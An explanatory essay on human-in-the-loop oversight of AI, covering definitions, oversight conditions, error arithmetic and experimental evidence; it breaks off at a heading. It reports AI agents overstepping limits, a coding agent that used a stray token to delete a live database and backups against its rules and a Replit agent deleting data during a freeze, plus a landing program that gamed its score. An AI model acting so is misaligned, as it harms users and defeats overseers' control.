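# Human-in-the-loop control of advanced AI systems: the case for and against

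## What does it mean to have a human in the loop?

An automated system has a human in the loop when it cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the action in time. People use these terms when they promise that humans will stay in charge of a machine, as in debates about the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, in military policy on autonomous weapons, and in the marketing of coding tools. Keeping this promise depends on a reviewer, who checks, approves or can stop the system's decisions. How much the reviewer can do varies widely, and a small change of settings can move a system from one arrangement to another.

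A deletion in April 2026 shows all three. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, was using an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported, from the founder's account, that the agent was working in a test copy of the software when it had a problem with its credentials. It found a token, a string of characters that works as a key, in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command deleted the live database and its backups within nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Railway later restored the data.

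Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company already had a feature that holds a deletion in a list of proposed changes until someone presses "deploy", which puts a human in the loop. A deletion from the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects, waits 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel it. This puts a human on the loop, provided that somebody looks in that time. The agent instead used an older programming interface that carried out commands at once and had no undo, so no person could have stepped in. By 1 May Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

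### The definitions for weapons

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. Human-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

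The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". Two days before it was issued, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* (2012), which divided robotic weapons into in-, on- and out-of-the-loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, pairs those labels with the directive's three classes, but they match only loosely. Semi-autonomous weapons, the class paired with "in the loop", include "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to the target after launch. A human has chosen that target but may have no way to call the missile back.

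It can even be unclear whether a human chose the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking what the commander selected. The same article describes Anduril's Altius drone, which the company marketed as having an operator "on the loop" although, by its chief executive's account, the operator makes the final decision on each target. The hardware could operate either way, so the label depends on how an army uses the weapon.

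Officials also get the policy wrong. In 2021 a US colonel responsible for drone defence said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point in the decision cycle. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this wrong. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By default, the 2012 version limited fully autonomous weapons to non-lethal force, but senior officials could approve exceptions. The Department of Defense replaced that version with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2023.

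The military version ties the phrase to one decision, the selection of a target, and the directive adds duties to test the weapon, train its operators and give them controls they can understand. Ordinary software has no equivalent, and the directive excludes systems for cyberspace operations. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of a well-defined meaning as a recognised problem. An agent that repairs a program may run hundreds of commands, and a vendor can claim a human in the loop whether the person approves every command, approves a plan at the start, or merely hands over the task. PocketOS had handed over a task, but nobody there had approved a deletion.

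### Four jobs under one name

People use "human in the loop" to describe four different jobs, which causes much of the confusion about the term. A person may approve individual actions, watch a system and stop it if necessary, set its goals and limits beforehand, or review the results afterwards. A person who approves actions is "in the loop", while one who watches is "on the loop". The other two jobs happen before and after the system acts, so people can do both carefully and still be unable to intervene during the action.

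In the military, "human judgment" largely means setting limits beforehand. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Some engineers and lawyers call this role "human in command". A bill that three members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would group several human roles into one requirement. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would subject any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". On a plain reading of "or", using a weapon could comply with the bill even if a person only watched.

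A limit on an agent can be an instruction or a barrier. PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, and the agent broke them. Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from July 2025, when the software engineer Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared "code and action freeze". In both cases the limit was an instruction that the agent could fail to follow. A barrier blocks the action even if the agent attempts it. For example, one of Railway's commands for deleting files does not run when an AI agent calls it. A narrower token would also have been a barrier. Railway offers tokens that reach a single project, but the one the agent found gave access to everything in the customer's account.

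The value of reviewing results afterwards depends on how much a person can still repair. Railway had separate disaster backups, so the damage to PocketOS was limited to lost time, missing bookings and a good deal of alarm. A review cannot bring back a missile that has been fired, but people can still use it to change the system before the next action, as Railway did when it added the delay.

### One answer or many

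The jobs differ in when a person acts, but Chiodo and colleagues ask how far the person's answer can change what the machine produces. They make the question exact with a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine. This is a program that runs by itself, pauses at certain points to query an outside source (the oracle), and continues with the answer. Here the developer writes the program, *T*, and a person supplies the answers, *f*. The developer cannot know *f* in advance; otherwise they could program the answers in and leave the person out. The program and the person together compute a result, written *T^f*, and the question becomes how much of that result depends on *f*.

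A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of outputs possible. The power to halt the program, which the person always has when asked, does not count. This gives three designs:

- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can stop the program but cannot otherwise alter its output, which is a fixed function of the input.
- In an *endpoint action* the program asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
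- In an *involved interaction* there are several real queries, possibly with no limit set in advance, and the program computes further between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner in a car. A driver who can accept or reject one proposed route is doing trivial monitoring. Choosing among several finished routes is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver helps decide where and when to travel, then the type of route, then the number of stops.

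By this standard, a prompt such as "Run this command, yes or no?" is trivial monitoring, even though it puts a human in the loop. A person is in the loop if the action needs their approval, and on the loop if it goes ahead unless they stop it, whereas the formal scheme is based on what the person can contribute beyond a refusal. A yes-or-no prompt could have stopped the PocketOS deletion. An agent built for repeated exchange might have asked how to handle the failed credential, whether it could use a token from an unrelated file, and which database the storage belonged to, and any of the answers could have changed what it did.

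The mathematics also doesn't account for how much a person can read. Twenty yes-or-no questions can, in principle, be replaced by a single choice from a list of 2^20 options (a little over a million), which formally makes them an endpoint action, but a person who can answer twenty questions cannot read a million options.

Chiodo and colleagues think that designs with more real queries have the greatest potential for safety, partly because each query shows something about what the machine is doing at that moment. They argue this from their formalism and from case studies of failures, without measuring outcomes. They also note that long exchanges tire people and that a stream of small questions may hardly affect the result. It can also be hard to establish that a query is real, since a program can request an answer and then not use it.

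### When a check is real

A reviewer can formally hold any of these positions and still have no effect on the risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person has causal power if some action open to them would make a relevant difference, and epistemic access if they know enough about the situation to choose that action. Self-control is the ability to stay attentive and follow through, and fitting intentions mean that the person wants to reduce the risk. To apply these conditions, an employer or designer could check whether the reviewer has authority, time, independent information, skill and a reason to care.

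A reviewer lacks authority if the stop button does not work or if the organisation ignores their reports. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".

A person with full authority to intervene may still lack the time to do so. In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while an Uber employee sat at the wheel, free to brake at any moment. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before it, about the time a person takes to react. The driver had also stopped paying attention, having looked down for the last six seconds after 19 minutes with nothing to do. For weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) classifies a system as fully autonomous if supervision is too limited to matter, even when a person is technically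 on the loop.

The reviewer's information should not come only from the system under review. The command that deleted the PocketOS data identified the storage by a string of letters and digits and did not mark it as the live database. A person who saw only that command, or only the agent's summary of it, would have had little basis for judging it. Sterz and colleagues do not make independent information a separate condition, but they warn that seeing a machine's answer first draws people towards evidence that fits it. This contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence calls for. One remedy they discuss is to show the output only after the reviewer has reached a view. Another, in the July 2026 weapons bill, would require commanders for five years to verify AI-generated targets through a source that is not AI.

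Sterz and colleagues leave skill out of the four-part definition because they think it contributes by helping a person meet the four conditions, and they doubt that anyone could meet them without it. For example, a doctor who cannot diagnose a disease is unlikely to notice that a machine has misdiagnosed it.

Conflicting duties often weaken a reviewer's reason to care. A hiring manager who must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the top-ranked candidates has a motive to leave the rankings alone. Accountability may make reviewers more attentive, but if every override requires a written report, some will stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designing the job to be motivating and satisfying makes the right intentions more likely. All of these conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough.

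### False alarms and misses

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning about a problem that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to flag a real one. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, 20 of which are mistakes, and each needs a reviewer's approval.

| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mistaken deletions | 15 caught | 5 misses |
| 980 correct deletions | 49 false alarms | 931 rightly approved |

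The catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false override rate, the share of the machine's correct decisions that the reviewer changes or blocks, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even with a 5% false override rate, 49 of the 64 deletions that the reviewer blocked were fine, because correct deletions far outnumber mistaken ones. As mistakes become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the objections, even for a good reviewer.

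Neither rate means much alone, because someone who blocks everything has a perfect catch rate and someone who approves everything never raises a false alarm. Suppose a stricter reviewer catches 19 of the 20 mistakes but also blocks 196 of the correct deletions. If each needless block wastes ten minutes, the extra strictness takes up about 25 more hours and saves four more databases. Most companies would accept that, but they might not if the mistaken deletions only removed old log files. Being stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The reviewer needs better information, more time or more skill to reduce both.

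Machines also make both errors, false alarms and misses. An early-warning system, which uses satellites, radars and computers to detect and report missile attacks, gives a false alarm when it reports missiles that nobody has fired. The human reviewer catches this error by disbelieving the warning, but would miss a real attack by doing the same.

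## Why might a human check make an AI system safer, or less safe?

Lawmakers and companies add human reviewers for many reasons, only some of which concern accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person might play. A reviewer may correct errors, stop the system in an emergency, slow it down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected or take responsibility. Some roles, such as preserving someone's job, have little to do with the decision. Policymakers rarely say which role they want, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether the reviewer is succeeding.

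### The case for a check

The simplest argument for a human check is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models the same 3,957 questions, on tasks such as spotting deception and judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question without help. Their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. Human errors were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). This is a reason to choose a person over a second AI model as the checker, at least if the person works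 independently.

People also know things that are not in the system's data. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that assumes blood transfusions are available when it calculates the risk of a medical treatment. The calculation is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it. Software also tends to do worst on rare cases, because its training data contain few of them, while a driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one.

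A human reviewer can also question whether an AI system has the right goal. Hiring software, for example, needs a measurable proxy for a "good employee", and it may predict that proxy perfectly even though the employer should have wanted something else. Crootof and colleagues retell the case of a program that had to land a simulated plane on an aircraft carrier with as little force as possible. The program learned to apply an enormous force, which overflowed the simulator's memory and registered as a tiny one, so it got a perfect score for a landing that would have killed the pilot. Its own measure showed no error, so only someone outside the program could see the problem.

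The same reasoning supports keeping the power to stop a system whose aims are wrong. Crootof and colleagues call this a "resilience" role, in which a person can shut down the whole system in an emergency, regardless of whether any one decision is sound. The role works only if the system lets people stop and change it, a property AI safety researchers call corrigibility.

A pause can help even when the reviewer has no special insight. Crootof and colleagues call this "friction". Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is an example. A named reviewer also gives the people affected someone to question and hold responsible.

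### Power over institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason to keep people involved, one that holds even if they are bad at catching mistakes. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. Officials use discretion in applying laws, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. If AI systems did all this work, institutions could keep running, and even appear to run well, while people's wishes mattered less and less. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying.

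The closest historical parallel Kulveit and colleagues offer is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income. Its government depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less need to listen to them. The parallel is suggestive, but staffing every post with people is weak protection. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, states staffed entirely by humans have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim that dependence on people limited how long such states could fail to meet basic human needs, and that automation could remove this limit.

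The argument supports keeping people necessary, which takes more than keeping them in the loop. A tax office that cannot operate without its inspectors has to take some account of them. An inspector who clicks "approve" only because a law requires it has much less leverage, since the office could work without the click and would save money by dropping it. Kulveit and colleagues expect mandatory oversight to serve mostly as a stopgap, because the incentive to get around a rule grows with the value the rule sacrifices.

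*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before machines could replace most officials and workers, institutions would still need people. The objection makes the danger conditional on continued progress, but it does not show that the mechanism is wrong.

### The case against

Human reviewers add errors of their own. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical hospital tool that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, overseen by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. The doctors have to work out which of the tool's diagnoses are wrong, and whenever they overrule a correct one, they add an error. Crootof and colleagues warn that carelessly combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", in which people slow the machine down and make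 its decisions less consistent, while its speed and rigidity prevent them from using their judgement.

A check can also reassure people without protecting them. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the risk. Reviewers may be falsely reassured too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that long use of AI erodes the skills that overseers need.

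Sometimes a human check fails because the reviewer receives the AI's error as a fact. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September 2026 that US forces had prepared to act against a Chinese ship during the war with Iran, based on a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error, and uses the case to argue that a human in the loop is a false comfort. The people planning the operation could have refused, but they had no reason to. However, someone did find the mistake in time, and it is unclear how, so the case may also include a human check that worked.

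Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that hand control to AI, and they see the same pressure on states, which fear falling behind militarily. This argument is most convincing where speed gives a competitive advantage and errors harm outsiders. A reviewer who prevents expensive mistakes may be an advantage to a company that pays for them, but if the harm falls on customers or bystanders, the company can gain by dropping a review that makes everyone else safer. A rule that binds only one country leaves competitors elsewhere free to do the same.

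### When review reduces errors

Some of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Two kinds of error remain after review: machine errors that the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and correct decisions that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer fixes more decisions than they spoil. This happens when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer makes wrong.

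A human check that reduces errors can start to add them as the machine improves, even if the reviewer performs just as well. For example, a reviewer might catch half of the machine's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct decisions. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer misses errors in 2.5% of all decisions and introduces errors in another 1.9%, so the error rate falls slightly, to 4.4%. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer misses errors in 0.5% of decisions and introduces them in almost 2%, so the error rate rises to about 2.5%. The break-even point is a machine error rate of 3.8%.

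If a system is bad enough, almost any human reviewer will improve its results. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. When MIDAS acted without human involvement, 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed them. The reviewers may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups of cases may have differed, and a 44% error rate is still poor when each error is a false accusation of fraud.

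The formula counts every error equally, but a missed error is often far worse than a wrong override. The table shows results for the same reviewer when a wrong override counts as one unit of harm and a missed error counts as 100.

| Machine error rate | Error rate after review | Cost per 1,000 decisions without review | Cost per 1,000 decisions with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% | 5,000 | 2,519 |
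| 1% | 2.5% | 1,000 | 520 |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 100 | 70 |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 10 | 25 |

When the machine errs in 1% of decisions, the reviewer more than doubles the number of errors but cuts their total harm almost in half. At that error rate, this reviewer is worth having if a missed error does at least about four times as much harm as a wrong override. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, the review is worth having unless the machine errs less than once in about 2,500 decisions.

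The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 deletions in the previous section. Review raised the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 54, of which five were missed mistakes and 49 were needless blocks. It was still worthwhile if losing a database is more than about three times as bad as a needless block, as it surely is.

These figures leave out the reviewer's time. If a wrong override wastes ten minutes and the error rate is 1%, review saves an average of 4.8 minutes per decision, so a reviewer who spends longer than that on each one loses more time than they save. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on this trade-off, in which an AI model reviewed figures that another AI had extracted from company accounts. Looking up a figure counted as three minutes of lost time and a missed error as ten hours, so checking every line saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The AI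 reviewer almost always checked either every line or none, and switched between the two near that rate. Human reviewers face the same trade-off, though they may behave differently.

In practice, the machine's error rate can also affect the reviewer's catch rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare faults. If a machine's error rate improves from 5% to 1%, the reviewer's catch rate may therefore fall below 50%, and the table would overstate the share of errors caught. A lower error rate also doesn't necessarily reduce harm. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

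### Errors that people and machines share

The catch rate in the formula refers to this particular machine's errors. A reviewer's general accuracy is a poor substitute for it, because the cases the machine gets wrong are often hard for people too. The groups in the study by Shi and colleagues were right on 62.5% of all questions but on only 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong. Always replacing Sonnet's answer with theirs would have corrected 12.7% of the answers and made 15.5% wrong, raising the error rate from 34.7% to 37.5%. A better rule would follow the people only when they are more likely to be right, but the researchers tried many such rules and found that, on average, they were no more accurate than the better of the two sources.

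*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital audit of 1,000 cases, in which clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. An unaided clinician would therefore miss 20% of the model's errors, about twice the 9.5% expected if the errors were independent.

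A human check catches fewer errors when the human and the AI tend to fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle, whoever writes the code. Similarly, the lesions that radiologists find difficult on mammograms are also difficult for AI. Language models may also share human blind spots because they learn from text that people wrote. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tend to make similar errors in forecasting, and that prompting the models to reason differently did not reliably fix this.

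Seeing the machine's answer can lead a reviewer to make the same errors as the machine. When Shi and colleagues showed groups of people three candidate answers from Sonnet, the groups were right on only 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%. The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the candidates caused the drop. If they did, showing reviewers the machine's answers can make them catch fewer of its errors, even while they look more accurate on the questions it gets right.

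Shared errors also make agreement less informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's view as independent confirmation, even though the person's and the AI's views rest partly on the same evidence, and so counts that evidence twice and becomes too confident. But *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organisations that use AI reviewers, shows that an independent human who overrides a unanimous verdict helps only if the human errs less often than such verdicts do. If unanimous verdicts are wrong 2% of the time and the human is wrong 10% of the time, overriding the verdicts at random does harm.

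*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that an organisation estimate the catch rate by planting known faults among the machine's outputs and counting how many the reviewer finds. It also suggests comparing how often the reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. Someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. The planted faults have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, because a reviewer who finds every misspelt name may still miss a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

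### Reasons outside the formula

For a system with wrong aims, the formula still holds, but nobody knows the numbers. The system might behave well for years and then do something disastrous, so its everyday error rate is a poor measure of the danger, and no one can measure a catch rate for a kind of failure that has not happened yet. The case for keeping a way to stop it depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely it seems, and informed people disagree widely about both. The formula does not cover the argument about institutions, because the loss of influence comes from the combined effect of moving many decisions from officials to machines, even though each move may be an improvement.

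Some reasons for a human check, such as responsibility and legitimacy, do not depend on accuracy. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the rule of law requires anyone who dispenses justice to be subject to the laws they apply. A machine cannot meet that condition, however few mistakes it makes. Crootof and colleagues likewise accept that a regulator may want a person in the loop for the sake of dignity or accountability, even if performance suffers somewhat.

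If a machine with a 1% error rate decides 10,000 benefit claims, adding the reviewer from the example means 148 more wrong decisions. Some societies may think those errors are justified if they get an official who can explain a refusal and reverse it. The errors are harder to defend if the official has no power to change the decision, because claimants then bear them and only appear to have someone to appeal to.

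## Do people improve AI decisions when this is tested?

Researchers can measure whether reviewers correct more decisions than they make worse. The most informative experiments test the machine alone, people alone, and people working with the machine. Most studies compare people working with the machine only to people alone, which shows whether the machine helps the person. A rule that requires a human in the loop assumes that the person helps the machine, and testing this requires a comparison with the machine alone. People can make better decisions with a tool than without it, yet still do worse than the tool would alone.

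### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks that were scored differently, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

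People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, scoring on average 0.46 higher than people alone. When the AI alone was better, the combination scored on average 0.54 lower than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results apply fairly directly to human review.

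One of the pooled studies shows this especially clearly because it used the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so it cannot explain the difference. To reduce the bird errors from 27% to 10%, participants must have caught at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI, a hypothesis that fits these numbers.

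The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain comes from only 34 results, so it could be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although much of the research had focused on those features.

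Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis, in *AutoAnalysis*, that covers only generative systems and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. The analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results come with a measurement of the AI alone. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

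So more capable models have not, on average, made people and AI together better than whichever of the two does better alone. This fits the arithmetic in the previous section, where a better machine is harder for a reviewer to improve. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to say whether the shortfall has grown. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models. Results vary so much between experiments in both analyses that neither average is a good forecast for any particular system.

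### Reviewers who see only what the machine saw

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an experiment in Switzerland on what changes when people can adjust a recommendation. The 292 participants, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, were asked to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each high-school student, they saw nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had selected estimates that were almost identical, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the chosen estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

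People who could not adjust the model's estimate chose the model 66% of the time. Letting people adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their average error, counting predictions made with and without the model, rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

A loss of 0.6 points is small, but the pattern of corrections is more troubling because a reviewer's main job is to stop the worst mistakes. Participants changed 64% of the estimates with smaller errors, but only 60% of those that were wrong by 26 points or more. When they changed a badly wrong estimate, they also moved it less, by 9.6 points on average compared with 11.3 for the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

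That conclusion is fair for this experiment, but the design made the job close to impossible. An estimate was badly wrong when a student had done far better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants knew nothing about the student beyond the profile. They also got no feedback to learn from. A teacher who knew the student might well have spotted the error. The experiment does show that being able to intervene makes people more willing to rely on a machine, even when they have no means of improving its decisions.

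Professional experience alone does not solve the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve decisions, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an addition test, which stood in for job performance, and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

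About a third of the participants chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and gave higher grades to men and to Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. They favoured women when they decided without AI, showed no preference between men and women with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

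The professionals often disagreed with the AI's grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI on every choice. They ignored much of the useful advice, and the bias still affected their choices. A company that audits its reviewers by counting how often they disagree with the AI would have found plenty of disagreement here and might have concluded that the oversight was working.

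Correcting the discrimination could have lowered the professionals' pay, which rewarded performance, because the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one in the researchers' own tests (about 91% accuracy against 85%). Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants, who put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Recruiters and loan officers face much the same conflict at work, which makes the experiment more realistic, but the result may reflect incentives as much as people's ability to notice bias.

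### Radiologists with good advice

Human reviewers have a better chance in medicine, because doctors have long training and often know things about the patient that the software does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. Every radiologist saw the chest X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologist also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned from more than 224,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five specialists as the right answer.

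The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help, and cut the distance from the right answer by 4%. A decision-maker who correctly combined the AI's estimates with the radiologists' information would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

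The flat average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. The AI improved diagnoses when it was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist revises a belief. Beliefs are easiest to combine as log odds, the logarithm of the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

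log odds after seeing the AI = *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading) + *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence).

For someone who reasons correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the last term contains only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The researchers estimated *d* at 0.88 and *b* at 0.26. Suppose a radiologist gives a condition a 50% chance, and the AI's evidence should raise that to 90%. With a *b* of 0.26, the radiologist's estimate would rise to only about 64%.

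Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but it cannot make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without the AI, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. The harm came from a second mistake, the double counting of shared evidence described in the previous section. These practising radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. For example, with a condition that affects 10% of patients, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow and put the probability at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30% based on the same shadow. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist takes it as new evidence of disease and revises upwards. The right revision may be downwards, because the AI is more accurate than most radiologists and gave a lower probability from the same evidence.

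The researchers then calculated who should decide each case. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. If a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without AI assistance. Nobody has tried this policy on those patients. It comes from the experimental data, treats one condition at a time, and depends on an algorithm from 2019. But the result suggests that a hospital can use both radiologists and AI without asking anyone to review the AI's answers.

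### Breast screening in Sweden

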